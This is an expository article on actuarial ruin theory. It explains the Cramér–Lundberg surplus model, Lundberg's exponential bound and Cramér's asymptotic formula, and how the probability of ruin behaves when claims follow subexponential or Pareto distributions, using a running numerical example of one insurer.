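# Cramér–Lundberg ruin theory and ruin under heavy-tailed losses

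## The insurer's surplus and the probability of ruin

Ruin theory is the branch of actuarial mathematics that studies how likely an insurer is to run out of money. The insurer starts with a reserve, collects premiums at a steady rate, and pays claims that arrive at random times and in random amounts. A larger reserve makes ruin less likely, by an amount that depends mostly on how rare very large claims are. If they are exponentially rare, the probability of ruin falls exponentially as the reserve grows. For the fatter-tailed claims that actuaries call subexponential, it falls only about as fast as large claims become rare, and a single claim can ruin an insurer with a large reserve.

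### The surplus and its path

The insurer begins with a reserve u and collects premiums at a constant rate c, so its premium income by time t is ct.

Claims arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ. In a short interval of length h the chance of a claim is about λh, the chance of two or more is negligible, and earlier claims have no influence on either. The gaps between claims then follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. Claim sizes are independent of one another and of the arrival times, and they all have the same distribution as a generic claim X with mean m. Write S(t) for the total of all claims up to time t. The surplus is

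U(t) = u + ct − S(t).

A graph of the surplus rises in a straight line with slope c between claims and drops vertically by the size of each claim. For example, an insurer with a reserve of 3 and a premium rate of 1.2 has a surplus of 4.8 at time 1.5, when its first claim, of 0.8, reduces the surplus to 4. Half a unit of time later, the surplus has risen to 4.6, and a claim of 2.5 reduces it to 2.1. After another half unit, it has risen to 2.7, and a claim of 3.2 leaves the insurer 0.5 short.

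The time of ruin is the first time at which the surplus is below zero. On many paths, ruin never occurs. The ruin probability ψ(u) is the probability that it ever occurs for an insurer that started with reserve u. Rolski (2010) points out in *Some Problems in the Theory of Risk* that "ruin" is a technical term here, since u may be just the amount that a company is willing to risk in one branch of its business, and ruin the point at which it has to do something drastic about that branch.

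The surplus rises between claims, so ruin can happen only when a claim occurs. Let M be the insurer's largest net loss (claims paid minus premiums received to date) immediately after any claim. Ruin happens exactly when M is greater than u, so ψ(u) = P(M > u).

The same formula describes a queue with one server. If claim sizes are treated as service times, and the premiums received between claims as the times between customers' arrivals, ψ(u) is the probability that a customer waits longer than u once the queue has reached a steady state. Many results about ruin are therefore published as results about waiting times.

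### Lundberg and Cramér

The model goes back to Filip Lundberg, a Swedish actuary who spent most of his career running insurance companies. Englund and Martin-Löf, in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, recount that he wrote his 1903 doctoral thesis to get a secure job as a schoolteacher, and chose a subject that needed as little reading as possible. The thesis described an insurer's total claims by what mathematicians now call a compound Poisson process, the S(t) above, which nobody had defined before. He introduced the probability of ruin in his work of 1926.

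Few people could read Filip Lundberg's work, which he wrote mostly in Swedish and in his own notation, and many who tried gave up. The exception was Harald Cramér, a number theorist who had taken a job at the Swedish insurance inspectorate around the new year of 1919. In his memoirs, quoted at length in Sundberg (2013), *”Institutets” historia under Stockholms högskolas tid*, Cramér recalled that one day he had to master a work by Lundberg, whom he had never heard of. Soon he was lecturing on it to the actuaries' society. He published a 22-page review of Lundberg's work in 1926, a survey in 1930 and a complete mathematical theory of ruin probabilities in 1955. In the obituary *Harald Cramer*, another Swedish actuary, O. Lundberg, doubted that anyone would have understood Filip Lundberg correctly without the 1926 review.

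Grandell's *Finite time ruin probabilities and martingales* (1991) credits the main classical results, including the exponential bound on ψ(u), to Lundberg's 1926 work and Cramér's 1930 survey. It adds that neither was fully rigorous, because the general theory of stochastic processes did not yet exist.

### When ruin is certain and when it is only possible

Claims cost the insurer λm per unit of time on average. The net profit condition requires the premium rate to exceed this average, c > λm. Actuaries express the margin as a safety loading θ, defined by c = (1+θ)λm, so a loading of 0.2 means the insurer charges 20% more than it expects to pay out.

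If premiums fall short of expected claims, then by the law of large numbers the average growth of the surplus, U(t)/t, converges to c − λm, which is negative. The surplus therefore tends to minus infinity, and no initial reserve is large enough to prevent ruin.

Ruin is certain even in the balanced case, c = λm, where the insurer breaks even on average. The surplus has no upward drift to carry it away from zero, while its random swings keep growing, so it will cross zero infinitely often, as Lemvig (2023) notes in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance (SkadeStok)*. The older proofs rely on fairly deep facts about random walks, but Grigutis, Karbonskis and Šiaulys (2023) give a shorter one in *Ruin probability for renewal risk models with neutral net profit condition*. They compare the insurer with a second one that has the same premiums and claims but pays slightly less on every claim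 above some fixed size. The second insurer can never do worse than the first, so its probability of survival is at least as high. It also satisfies the net profit condition, so the standard formulas apply to it and give a probability of survival that shrinks to zero as the discount does. The first insurer's probability of survival must therefore be zero.

The argument is easiest to follow for an insurer with no reserve. By the formula for ψ(0) below, the second insurer then survives with probability 1 − λm*/c, where m* is its slightly reduced mean claim. This probability goes to zero as m* rises to m, so the balanced insurer has zero probability of surviving without a reserve. The same is true if it starts with a positive reserve u. Starting from nothing, it has probability exp(−λu/c) of collecting u in premiums before the first claim arrives. If it could then survive from u with positive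 probability, it could also survive from zero with positive probability, which contradicts the result for no reserve.

If c > λm, the surplus drifts to plus infinity, so the worst net loss M is finite and ψ(u) goes to zero as u grows. But ψ(u) stays positive for every u, because enough claims could arrive in the first period to exhaust the reserve and that period's premiums. This is possible for any reserve because claims exceed some fixed positive size with positive probability, and a Poisson process gives every number of claims in a period a positive probability. The insurer therefore needs the reserve to cover early losses, since the premium margin protects it only in the long run.

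### An insurer with no reserve

There is one value of ψ that depends on nothing but the safety loading:

ψ(0) = 1/(1+θ).

To see why, write φ(u) = 1 − ψ(u) for the probability of survival and watch the insurer for a short time h. With probability about 1 − λh no claim arrives, and the surplus rises to u + ch. With probability about λh a claim arrives and leaves roughly u − X. Averaging φ over the two cases must give back φ(u), and letting h shrink turns this into the equation

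cφ′(u) = λ(φ(u) − E[φ(u − X)]),

where φ counts as zero when its argument is negative. Now integrate both sides over all u from zero to infinity. Since φ climbs to 1, the left side becomes c(1 − φ(0)), or cψ(0). For the right side, take a claim of a given size x. The curve φ(u − x) is the curve φ(u) moved to the right by x, and because both level off at height 1, the area between them is exactly x. Averaging over claim sizes gives m. Hence cψ(0) = λm, and dividing by c gives the result.

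The formula depends on the claim distribution only through its mean. Grandell calls this an insensitivity result. It doesn't require Poisson arrivals, since he and Björk showed in 1985 that it holds for any stationary and ergodic stream of claims (roughly, one whose statistical pattern stays the same over time and can be learned from a single long record).

An insurer with a 20% loading and no initial reserve has a probability of ruin ψ(0) of 1/1.2, about 83%. Because ψ(0) depends only on the loading, the claim distribution affects only how ψ(u) falls as the initial reserve u increases.

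### Light tails, heavy tails and a running example

A distribution is light-tailed if E[exp(rX)] is finite for some r > 0, or equivalently if P(X > x) stays below a·exp(−bx) for some positive a and b. It is heavy-tailed if E[exp(rX)] is infinite for every r > 0.

The exponential distribution with mean 1 has tail P(X > x) = exp(−x). It is light-tailed because E[exp(rX)] is finite for any r below 1, where it equals 1/(1 − r). The Pareto distribution, whose tail falls like a power of x, is heavy-tailed because exp(rx) eventually outgrows any power of x, so the expectation diverges for any positive r. Rolski's other standard examples of heavy tails are the lognormal distribution and the Weibull distribution with shape parameter below 1. A heavy-tailed distribution can still have finite variance, as the lognormal does, since all its moments are finite.

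One insurer will serve as the running example, in two versions. Claims arrive at rate λ = 1 with mean m = 1, the safety loading is θ = 0.2, and the premium rate is therefore c = 1.2. Money is thus in units of the average claim and time in units of the average gap between claims, so a reserve of 10 would pay for ten average claims. In the first version claims are exponential. In the second they are Pareto, with

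P(X > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3).

This also has mean 1. Its variance is 3, against 1 for the exponential.

| Claim size x | P(X > x), exponential | P(X > x), Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0046 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00075 |

A Pareto claim is less likely than an exponential claim to exceed any given size up to about 2, and the median Pareto claim is 0.52, compared with 0.69 for the exponential. Above that size the order reverses, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows quickly. About one Pareto claim in 1,331 exceeds 20, compared with one exponential claim in 485 million.

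In both versions, the insurer earns 0.2 per unit of time on average, which is small compared with the random variation in claims. Over 100 units of time, or 100 average gaps between claims, the expected profit is 20, while the standard deviation of total claims is about 14 in the exponential version and 20 in the Pareto version. The insurer therefore still has a fair chance of an overall loss over that period.

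### What the model leaves out

No real insurer matches this model exactly. In the model, the premium rate stays constant whatever happens to the surplus. Lundberg himself pointed out that the rate would have to vary to stop the surplus from growing without limit. Lemvig similarly objects that shareholders would want some of the money as dividends. The model also assumes that the reserve earns no interest and that inflation does not erode it.

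The claim rate and the claim distribution are also fixed. In practice, customers come and go, some kinds of claim are seasonal, and others, such as flood claims, may become more frequent over the years. A changing number of customers matters little if premiums rise and fall in proportion to the claim rate. Grandell shows that one can then rescale time to run faster when claims are more frequent, which gives the classical model with the same probability of ruin. This method fails if the risk changes without a matching change in the premium.

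The unlimited horizon is an idealisation, since nobody manages a company forever, and how much it matters depends on the case. In the running example with exponential claims and a reserve of 10, the probability of ruin is 2.4% within 10 units of time, 14.0% within 100 and 15.7% over all time, according to exact values that Grandell takes from a 1971 table by Wikstad and the formula for ψ(u) under exponential claims. The infinite-horizon figure is therefore close enough for an insurer concerned with the next hundred claims, but not for one concerned with only the next ten.

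Independence between claims is probably the most dangerous assumption to get wrong. Minier, Loisel and Mamode Khan (2026), in *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue*, drop this assumption in a model of an insurer that covers damage from PFAS, the persistent industrial compounds known as "forever chemicals". Each main claim brings a secondary claim in the same period, for clean-up or health care, and every secondary claim recurs in the next period with probability ρ. One main claim therefore leads to 1/(1 − ρ) secondary claims on average, which is two if ρ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Minier and colleagues suggest that ρ should be at least 0.5 for PFAS, but they say this rests on intuition because insurers do not yet have the data. They compare the model with two versions that have weaker dependence, and find that an insurer that neglects the dependence underestimates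 its risk.

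## The adjustment coefficient and Lundberg's exponential bound

When claims are independent and light-tailed, the ruin probability ψ(u) usually falls exponentially as the reserve u grows, at a rate R called the adjustment coefficient or Lundberg exponent. Lundberg's inequality is ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru) for every u. Cramér later showed that no larger exponent would work.

### The equation for R

Choose a positive number r and follow the quantity exp(−rU(t)). It is close to zero when the surplus is large, and it exceeds 1 once the surplus is negative. Premiums received up to time t multiply it by exp(−rct), and each claim X multiplies it by exp(rX). The number of claims has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the sizes are independent, so the claims multiply its average by exp(λt(E[exp(rX)] − 1)). Altogether,

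E[exp(−rU(t))] = exp(−ru) · exp(t·g(r)), where g(r) = λ(E[exp(rX)] − 1) − cr.

So g(r) is the rate at which the average of exp(−rU(t)) grows. For some r the average shrinks over time and for others it explodes. The adjustment coefficient is the positive r at which it stays constant, which makes R the positive solution of

λ(E[exp(rX)] − 1) = cr.

When the insurer in the running example has exponential claims, E[exp(rX)] is 1/(1 − r). The equation becomes r/(1 − r) = 1.2r, and its positive solution is R = 1/6.

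If we substitute c = (1+θ)λm and divide by λ, the equation becomes E[exp(rX)] = 1 + (1+θ)mr, which no longer depends on the claim rate λ, as Chen (2026) notes in *M8 Ruin Models*. An insurer that doubles its business at the same loading therefore keeps the same R, and its gains and losses follow the same pattern at twice the speed.

The equation has at most one positive solution because g is convex and g(0) = 0. Its second derivative, λE[X² exp(rX)], is positive, and its slope at zero, λm − c, is negative under the net profit condition. The curve therefore falls below zero at first and can return to zero only once. Without the net profit condition, the slope at zero would be zero or positive, and the equation would have no positive solution.

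### When there is no R

If claims are heavy-tailed, E[exp(rX)] is infinite for every positive r, so the equation has no positive solution. The insurer in the running example therefore has no adjustment coefficient when its claims are Pareto.

Light tails alone do not quite guarantee that R exists. Rolski gives a sufficient condition, which is that E[exp(rX)] grows without limit as r approaches the upper end of the range where it is finite. The exponential distribution meets this condition. When its mean is 1, for example, E[exp(rX)] = 1/(1 − r), which goes to infinity as r approaches 1. Any distribution with a cap on claim size also meets it, including a capped Pareto.

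The condition fails when E[exp(rX)] is still finite at the end of its range and then jumps to infinity. The curve g may then stop while it is still below zero. Grandell excludes this case as "rather pathological", but it occurs for a standard distribution, the inverse Gaussian, which Rolski suggests as an example of such a jump. With mean 1 and variance 1, its generating function is

E[exp(rX)] = exp(1 − √(1 − 2r)) for r up to 1/2,

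and infinite beyond that. At r = 1/2 it equals e, about 2.72. R exists if the straight line 1 + (1+θ)r is no higher than this at the same point. With a 20% loading the line has only reached 1.6, so there is a solution. With a loading above about 244% the line is still higher than the curve when the curve ends, and there is no R. Oddly, the insurer loses its adjustment coefficient by charging more, although charging more makes it safer.

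The ruin probability still falls exponentially in that case. *A Lundberg-type inequality for an inhomogeneous renewal risk model* (Andrulytė, Bernackaitė et al., 2015) states the classical result in a form that covers it. If claims are light-tailed and the net profit condition holds, there is a positive H such that ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Hu) for every u, and H can be R when R exists. So when R does not exist, an exponential bound is ruled out only if the claims are heavy-tailed.

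### Margin and variance

The equation for R rarely has a solution in closed form, but there is a simple upper bound. For positive x, exp(x) is greater than 1 + x + x²/2, so

1 + (1+θ)mR = E[exp(RX)] > 1 + mR + R²E[X²]/2.

Cancelling the common terms and dividing by R leaves

R < 2θm/E[X²].

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by λ turns the upper bound on R into twice the insurer's expected profit per unit of time, divided by the variance of its total claims per unit of time. The bound therefore rises with the profit margin and falls as claims become more variable. Since E[X²] is the variance of a claim plus m², two insurers with the same mean claim and the same loading can have very different upper bounds.

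The upper bound on R is also the exact exponent in a simpler model. Grandell models the surplus as a Brownian motion with drift β and variance δ² per unit of time, and finds R = 2β/δ². So we'd get the two-moment formula if we ignored everything about the claims except their mean and variance. The true R is lower because the higher moments of a positive claim all add to E[exp(RX)].

The gap between R and the ceiling varies. For the insurer in the running example, with exponential claims, R is 0.167 and the ceiling is 0.2. In an example from Chen, the loading is 40%, half of the claims are exponential with mean 1/3, and the other half are exponential with mean 1/7. R is then 1 and the ceiling is 1.45. Chen notes that the ceiling can be a good approximation to R when R is small.

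Using the formula as an estimate without first checking that R exists is risky, because it can give a plausible value even when there is no adjustment coefficient. The Pareto version of the running insurer has none, but its E[X²] is 4, so the formula gives 0.1, about 60% of the exponential insurer's coefficient.

### Lundberg's inequality

Suppose that c > λm and that R exists. Then, for every reserve u ≥ 0,

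ψ(u) ≤ exp(−Ru).

The martingale proof that most textbooks now use comes from Gerber's *Martingales in risk theory* (1973), though Rolski notes that Kingman had obtained similar inequalities for queues in 1964. A martingale is a random process whose expected future value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

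1. **The process exp(−RU(t)) is a martingale.** Between times t and t + s it is multiplied by the random factor exp(−R(U(t+s) − U(t))), whose average is exp(s·g(R)) = 1. Most of the model's assumptions enter here. The constant premium rate, the Poisson arrivals and the independent claims with a common distribution ensure that the factor doesn't depend on the past. Light tails make its average finite, and the definition of R makes the average exactly 1.

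2. **Stop the process at ruin, or at a fixed time t if ruin has not happened by then.** Let T be the time of ruin. By the optional stopping theorem, a fair game stays fair if the player quits by a rule that looks only at the past and takes effect by a fixed date. The average value at the stopping time is therefore the starting value, exp(−Ru). We need the fixed date because T is infinite on every path that survives.

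3. **Split the average into two parts.** One part comes from the paths with ruin by time t, and the other from the paths without it. Both are positive, so the first part alone is at most exp(−Ru).

4. **Compare the first part with the probability of ruin.** At ruin the surplus is negative, and R is positive, so exp(−RU(T)) is greater than 1. The first part is therefore at least P(T ≤ t). This step needs the net profit condition, since without it there would be no positive R.

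5. **Let t grow.** Steps 3 and 4 give P(T ≤ t) ≤ exp(−Ru) for every t. As t goes to infinity, the left side rises to ψ(u).

Only the first step uses the details of the claims process, so the inequality still holds under many changes to the model. Chen's proof, by induction on the number of claims, shows what is needed. Let W be the waiting time until the first claim, so the surplus just after it is u + cW − X. Suppose exp(−Ru) bounds the probability of ruin within n claims for every reserve u. The probability of ruin within n + 1 claims is then at most the average of exp(−R(u + cW − X)), because this expression is greater than 1 if the first claim causes ruin, and otherwise it bounds the probability of ruin within the next n claims. The average equals exp(−Ru) times E[exp(−R(cW − X))], and the second factor is 1 by the definition of R.

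The bound holds for any independent gaps between claims with a common distribution, exponential or not, provided some positive R satisfies E[exp(−R(cW − X))] = 1. Andrulytė and colleagues let every gap and every claim have its own distribution. They still get an exponential bound for all reserves above some level, if the claims are uniformly light-tailed, very long gaps contribute little to the average gap, and the insurer makes a profit on average in the long run, but they no longer have an equation for the exponent. *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* (2026) treats a more complicated process of claims and derives both a generalised equation for R and the inequality, again by a martingale argument.

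The proof also works if g(ρ) is negative, because exp(−ρU(t)) then shrinks on average and the equality in step 2 becomes an inequality. *A Note on Positive Supermartingales in Ruin Theory* (Schmidt, 1989) gives an elementary proof that ψ(u) ≤ exp(−ρu) for every such ρ. An actuary who can't solve for R exactly can therefore use any trial value at which g is zero or negative. The bound also covers the inverse Gaussian case with a loading of 300%, where there is no R but g(1/2) is negative, so ψ(u) is at most exp(−u/2).

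In *The Surplus Process as a Fair Game*, Gerber interprets the martingale economically. Suppose an insurer's utility from a surplus of s is (1 − exp(−Rs))/R. This rises with s but levels off at 1/R, so the insurer is risk-averse. At the premium rate c, its expected utility stays constant. R is therefore the level of risk aversion at which an insurer would consider its premium just fair, and a larger premium margin corresponds to a more risk-averse insurer.

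In the same paper, Gerber proves more generally that if the surplus is a fair game in terms of some increasing utility function, then under mild conditions ruin is less than certain exactly when the utility has an upper limit. For example, an insurer that breaks even on average, with c = λm, plays a fair game in money, so its utility function is s. This function has no upper limit, so ruin is certain.

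### The deficit at ruin

The proof throws away two things: the paths that survive, in step 3, and the amount by which exp(−RU(T)) exceeds 1, in step 4. Grandell shows that the first costs nothing in the end. On paths without ruin by time t, the surplus is not negative, so exp(−RU(t)) is at most 1. Since the surplus drifts to infinity, this quantity goes to zero on the paths that survive for ever, and so does its contribution to the average. What remains is an exact formula:

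ψ(u) = exp(−Ru) / E[exp(−RU(T)) | ruin].

Here −U(T) is the deficit, the amount the insurer is short when ruin occurs. The bound exceeds the true probability only because ruin usually leaves a deficit. If the surplus moved continuously, as in the Brownian model, it would be exactly zero at ruin, and ψ(u) would equal exp(−Ru).

For exponential claims we can work out the deficit. The exponential distribution has no memory: if a claim is larger than the available surplus, the excess has the same distribution as a whole claim, whatever the surplus was. The denominator is therefore E[exp(RX)]. In the running example this is 1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2, so

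ψ(u) = (1/1.2) exp(−u/6).

For other claim distributions, the deficit generally depends on the reserve in a complicated way, and the exact formula is hard to use. Grandell thinks that martingales are very good for inequalities and for exact results in special cases, but that analytical methods seem better for asymptotic results.

### Cramér's asymptotic formula

Cramér's result is that, as u goes to infinity,

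ψ(u) ~ C exp(−Ru), with C = (c − λm) / (λE[X exp(RX)] − c).

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The numerator of C is the steepness of g at 0, and the denominator is its steepness at R, where g returns to zero. The denominator is also the average rate at which the surplus would fall under the changed claim distribution that R induces on paths to ruin. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* uses this change of distribution to give another proof of the inequality.

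The modern proof, which Rolski credits to Feller, turns the problem into a renewal equation. Start from the equation for the survival probability, cφ′(u) = λ(φ(u) − E[φ(u − X)]), and integrate it from 0 to u. After some rearrangement this gives

ψ(u) = (λ/c) ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > y) dy + (λ/c) ∫₀ᵘ ψ(u − y) P(X > y) dy.

The two terms of the equation correspond to two possibilities when the surplus first falls below its starting level u. If it falls by more than u, ruin is immediate, which gives the first term. If it falls by a smaller amount y, the insurer carries on as if it had started with u − y, which gives the second term. The function (λ/c)P(X > y) acts as a density for the size of the fall, but it integrates to λm/c, which is less than 1, because the surplus may never fall below its starting level.

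Renewal theory requires a density that integrates to 1, and multiplying the equation by exp(Ru) supplies the missing probability. The unknown function becomes Z(u) = exp(Ru)ψ(u), and the density becomes exp(Ry)(λ/c)P(X > y). The new density integrates to λ(E[exp(RX)] − 1)/(cR), which equals 1 by the definition of R.

The renewal theorem now applies. In its usual setting, where a machine part is replaced each time it wears out, the replacement rate converges to 1 divided by the mean lifetime. Here the falls in the surplus correspond to lifetimes, so Z(u) converges to the integral of exp(Ru) times the first term, divided by the mean of the new density. Lemvig sets out the steps and leaves the final calculation as an exercise. The integral is (c − λm)/(cR), the mean is (λE[X exp(RX)] − c)/(cR), and their ratio is C.

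The one exception is when E[X exp(RX)] is infinite. The mean is then infinite too, so Z(u) goes to zero and the ruin probability falls slightly faster than exp(−Ru). This happens with the inverse Gaussian claims above if the loading is exactly at the threshold of about 244%, where R is at the end of the range.

### Comparing the bound with the formula

Cramér's formula is usually much closer to the true ruin probability than Lundberg's inequality. In Rolski's example, claims are an equal mixture of exponentials with means 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and λ and c are both 1. The loading is about 64%, R is 0.485 and C is 0.551.

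| Reserve u | Exact ψ(u) | C exp(−Ru) | exp(−Ru) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.611 | 0.551 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.348 | 0.339 | 0.616 |
| 2.25 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.336 |

The asymptotic formula is within 1% of the exact value once the reserve is about 2.8 times the mean claim. Lundberg's bound, exp(−Ru), is about 80% too high at u = 2.25 and doesn't improve for larger u. The ratio of exp(−Ru) to ψ(u) tends to 1/C, which is 1.8 here, although their difference goes to zero because both do. Chen says that ψ(u) is close to exp(−Ru) for large reserves, and that actuaries often use one to approximate the other, but the two are close only in absolute terms.

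Lundberg's inequality holds at every initial reserve u, while the asymptotic formula describes only the limit as u goes to infinity. An insurer with a given reserve can't tell from the formula alone whether it overstates or understates the probability of ruin, or by how much. In Rolski's example, the formula gives a probability that is 10% too low at u = 0 and 2.5% too low at u = 1. The inequality never understates the probability. An insurer can also use it to set the reserve, since holding ln(1/ε)/R is enough to keep the probability of ruin below ε.

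It is possible to have a guarantee at every u and more precision too. Rolski presents two-sided bounds, due to Taylor in 1976, of the form

a₋ exp(−Ru) ≤ ψ(u) ≤ a₊ exp(−Ru).

The constants a₋ and a₊ are the smallest and largest values, over all x that a claim can exceed, of the ratio

exp(Rx) ∫ₓ^∞ P(X > y) dy / ∫ₓ^∞ exp(Ry) P(X > y) dy.

In the example with three exponentials, the ratio falls from 0.611 at x = 0 towards 0.515 as x grows. So ψ(1) must lie between 0.317 and 0.376, and the exact value is 0.348. For exponential claims the ratio is the same at every x, so the two bounds coincide and Cramér's formula is exact. Rolski shows that this happens only for exponential claims.

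The exponent also matters more than the precise definition of ruin. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (Aurzada and Buck, 2019) studies insurers that may survive a negative surplus, for example because they have a grace period or can find an investor. Aurzada and Buck show that when R exists, and under mild conditions, such arrangements change the constant C but not R.

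Even the constant can change only modestly. In one of their examples, an investor appears with probability p each time the surplus becomes negative, however large the deficit, and supports the insurer until the surplus is back to zero. With p = 1/2 and a 20% loading, their formula gives a ruin probability only one seventh lower than without the investor. The rescued insurer starts again with no reserve, so it will probably need another rescue soon.

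### The running insurer with exponential claims

Under the formula ψ(u) = (1/1.2) exp(−u/6), each extra unit of reserve multiplies the probability of ruin by exp(−1/6), or about 0.85. For a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs a reserve of 6 ln(1000/1.2), or about 40. Each further tenfold reduction requires another 6 ln 10, or about 13.8, so a probability of 1 in a million requires a reserve of about 82.

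The table compares the exact values with Lundberg's bound. The last column gives the exact values for an insurer with half the loading.

| Reserve u | Exact ψ(u), θ = 0.2 | Bound exp(−u/6), θ = 0.2 | Exact ψ(u), θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.366 |
| 30 | 0.00561 | 0.00674 | 0.0595 |
| 60 | 0.0000378 | 0.0000454 | 0.00389 |

The bound is 20% too high at every u, but this makes little difference to the choice of reserve. For a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, an insurer that relied on the bound would hold 41.4 instead of 40.4. The excess is about 1.1 whatever the target.

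The loading makes a much bigger difference. For exponential claims, R = θ/((1+θ)m), so halving θ from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces R from 1/6 to 1/11. With no reserve, this raises the probability of ruin only from 83% to 91%. But the effect grows with the reserve because R is in the exponent. Ruin becomes about 11 times as likely at u = 30 and about 100 times as likely at u = 60. The reserve needed for a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000 rises from 40 to 75, and each further tenfold reduction in that probability requires another 25.3 of reserve.

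Raising the loading has a more limited effect on R. A loading of 100% gives an R of only 1/2, and no loading can bring R up to 1, because E[exp(rX)] is infinite for r ≥ 1. So however much the insurer charges, its ruin probability can't fall at a faster exponential rate than the tail of a single claim, exp(−x).

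## Subexponential claims and the ruin formula they give

When the running insurer has Pareto claims there is no adjustment coefficient, so neither Lundberg's inequality nor Cramér's formula applies. A different formula does. It holds for claims that are subexponential, which means roughly that a large total almost always contains one claim that is large enough by itself. For large reserves,

ψ(u) ~ (1/θ) · (1/m) ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > y) dy.

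Apart from the factor 1/θ, the right-hand side depends only on the claim distribution, so the ruin probability falls about as slowly as the probability of a large claim.

### The total and the largest claim

Take n independent claims X₁, …, Xₙ with the same distribution as X. The distribution is subexponential if, for every n ≥ 2,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(X > x) → n as x → ∞.

An equivalent definition compares the total with the largest claim:

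P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) → 1 as x → ∞.

The total is never smaller than the largest claim, so if the two are about equally likely to exceed x, the largest claim almost always exceeds x when the total does.

The definitions agree because the largest of n claims exceeds x with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = P(X > x), and this is close to np when p is small. Dividing the probability that the sum exceeds x by np or by P(max > x) therefore gives the same limit. Goldie and Klüppelberg's *Subexponential Distributions* credits the convolution form (the one with limit n) to Chistyakov, who introduced it in 1964 and also proved that checking n = 2 is enough.

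The Pareto claims of the insurer in the running example are subexponential because the probability that two independent claims total more than x, divided by P(X > x), tends to 2 as x grows. If the total exceeds x, either both claims exceed x/2, or one is at most x/2 and the other makes up the rest. Both exceed x/2 with probability (1 + x/4)^(−6), which is negligible next to P(X > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3) for large x. If one claim has size y ≤ x/2, the other must exceed x − y. The ratio P(X > x − y)/P(X > x) tends to 1 for each fixed y and never exceeds 8, so its average over y also tends to 1. Either claim can be the smaller one, which gives the limit of 2.

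For exponential claims both steps fail. Two claims both exceed x/2 with probability exp(−x/2)², which is exp(−x), exactly the probability that a single claim exceeds x. And a smaller claim of size y multiplies the other claim's chance of making up the total by exp(y), however large x is. The exact result is

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = (1 + x) exp(−x),

so the ratio to P(X > x) is 1 + x, which grows without limit.

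This follows from the joint density of the two claims. For exponential claims of sizes y and x − y, it is exp(−y) · exp(−(x − y)) = exp(−x), which doesn't depend on y, so every way of dividing a given total between the two claims is equally likely. For the Pareto claims, an even split of a total of 100 has a density about 31,000 times lower than a split into 0 and 100.

The table gives the probability that two claims exceed x in total, divided by the probability that the larger one exceeds x.

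| x | Exponential claims | Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.03 |

The Pareto ratio converges to 1 slowly. At x = 20, ten times the expected total of two claims, it is still 18% above 1.

### Long-tailed and regularly varying distributions

Subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed, but not every heavy-tailed distribution is subexponential. Between the two classes lie the long-tailed distributions, for which

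P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) → 1 for every fixed y.

If a long-tailed claim exceeds some very large x, it almost certainly exceeds x + y too, for any fixed y. Every subexponential distribution is long-tailed and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but neither converse holds.

Beck, Blath and Scheutzow (2013), in *A new class of large claim size distributions*, use the "Peter-and-Paul" distribution as an example that is heavy-tailed but not long-tailed. It takes the value 2ᵏ with probability 2^(−k), for k = 1, 2 and so on. It isn't long-tailed because P(X > x) halves at each power of two, so a small increase in x can halve it even when x is large. The distribution isn't subexponential either. A single claim of exactly 2ᵏ doesn't exceed 2ᵏ, but adding any second claim takes the total over. For every large k, the total of two claims is therefore about twice as likely as the larger claim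 to exceed 2ᵏ.

Distributions that are long-tailed but not subexponential are harder to find. Goldie and Klüppelberg cite 1980 examples by Pitman and by Embrechts and Goldie. Long-tailedness only controls the effect of adding a small claim to a large one, so it doesn't rule out a distribution under which two medium claims, each around x/2, are as likely as one claim above x.

Beck and colleagues define a class of distributions for which, when the total is large, all the claims except the largest stay of ordinary size. They show that a distribution is subexponential exactly when it belongs to this class and is also long-tailed. The class includes some light-tailed distributions, such as the one with density proportional to exp(−x)/(1 + x²). A large total of two such claims consists of one large claim and one ordinary claim. The ordinary claim still matters because it slightly reduces how large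 the other must be, and with a light tail even a small reduction makes the required size noticeably more likely. As a result, for large x, the total is about five times as likely as a single claim to exceed x, compared with twice as likely for a subexponential distribution.

Regular variation is a stronger condition than subexponentiality. It compares the tail at x with the tail at a multiple of x. A distribution is regularly varying with tail index α if

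P(X > tx) / P(X > x) → t^(−α) for every t > 0.

A regularly varying distribution with index α has a tail equal to x^(−α) times a factor that changes more slowly than any power of x. The insurer in the running example has Pareto claims with α = 3, so doubling a large x divides P(X > x) by about 8. Geiss and Geiss (2018) prove in *Non-Life Insurance Mathematics* that every regularly varying distribution is subexponential.

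The lognormal distribution, and the Weibull distribution with shape parameter below 1, are subexponential but not regularly varying, because their tails eventually fall faster than any power of x. Take the Weibull distribution with tail exp(−√(2x)), which also has mean 1. Adding a fixed amount to a large x hardly changes √(2x), so the distribution is long-tailed. But doubling x multiplies the tail by exp(−0.59√x), which goes to zero as x grows, whereas regular variation would require this factor to approach 2^(−α) for some α.

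A good way to compare these distributions is by the average amount by which claims larger than x exceed x. In the lognormal formula, σ² is the variance of the logarithm of the claim. That formula, given by Goldie and Klüppelberg, is an approximation for large x, and the others are exact.

| Distribution | P(X > x) | Average excess above x | Subexponential | Regularly varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
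| Exponential | exp(−x) | 1 | no | no |
| Weibull, shape 1/2 | exp(−√(2x)) | 1 + √(2x) | yes | no |
| Lognormal | no simple form | σ²x / ln x | yes | no |
| Pareto, α = 3 | (1 + x/2)^(−3) | 1 + x/2 | yes | yes |

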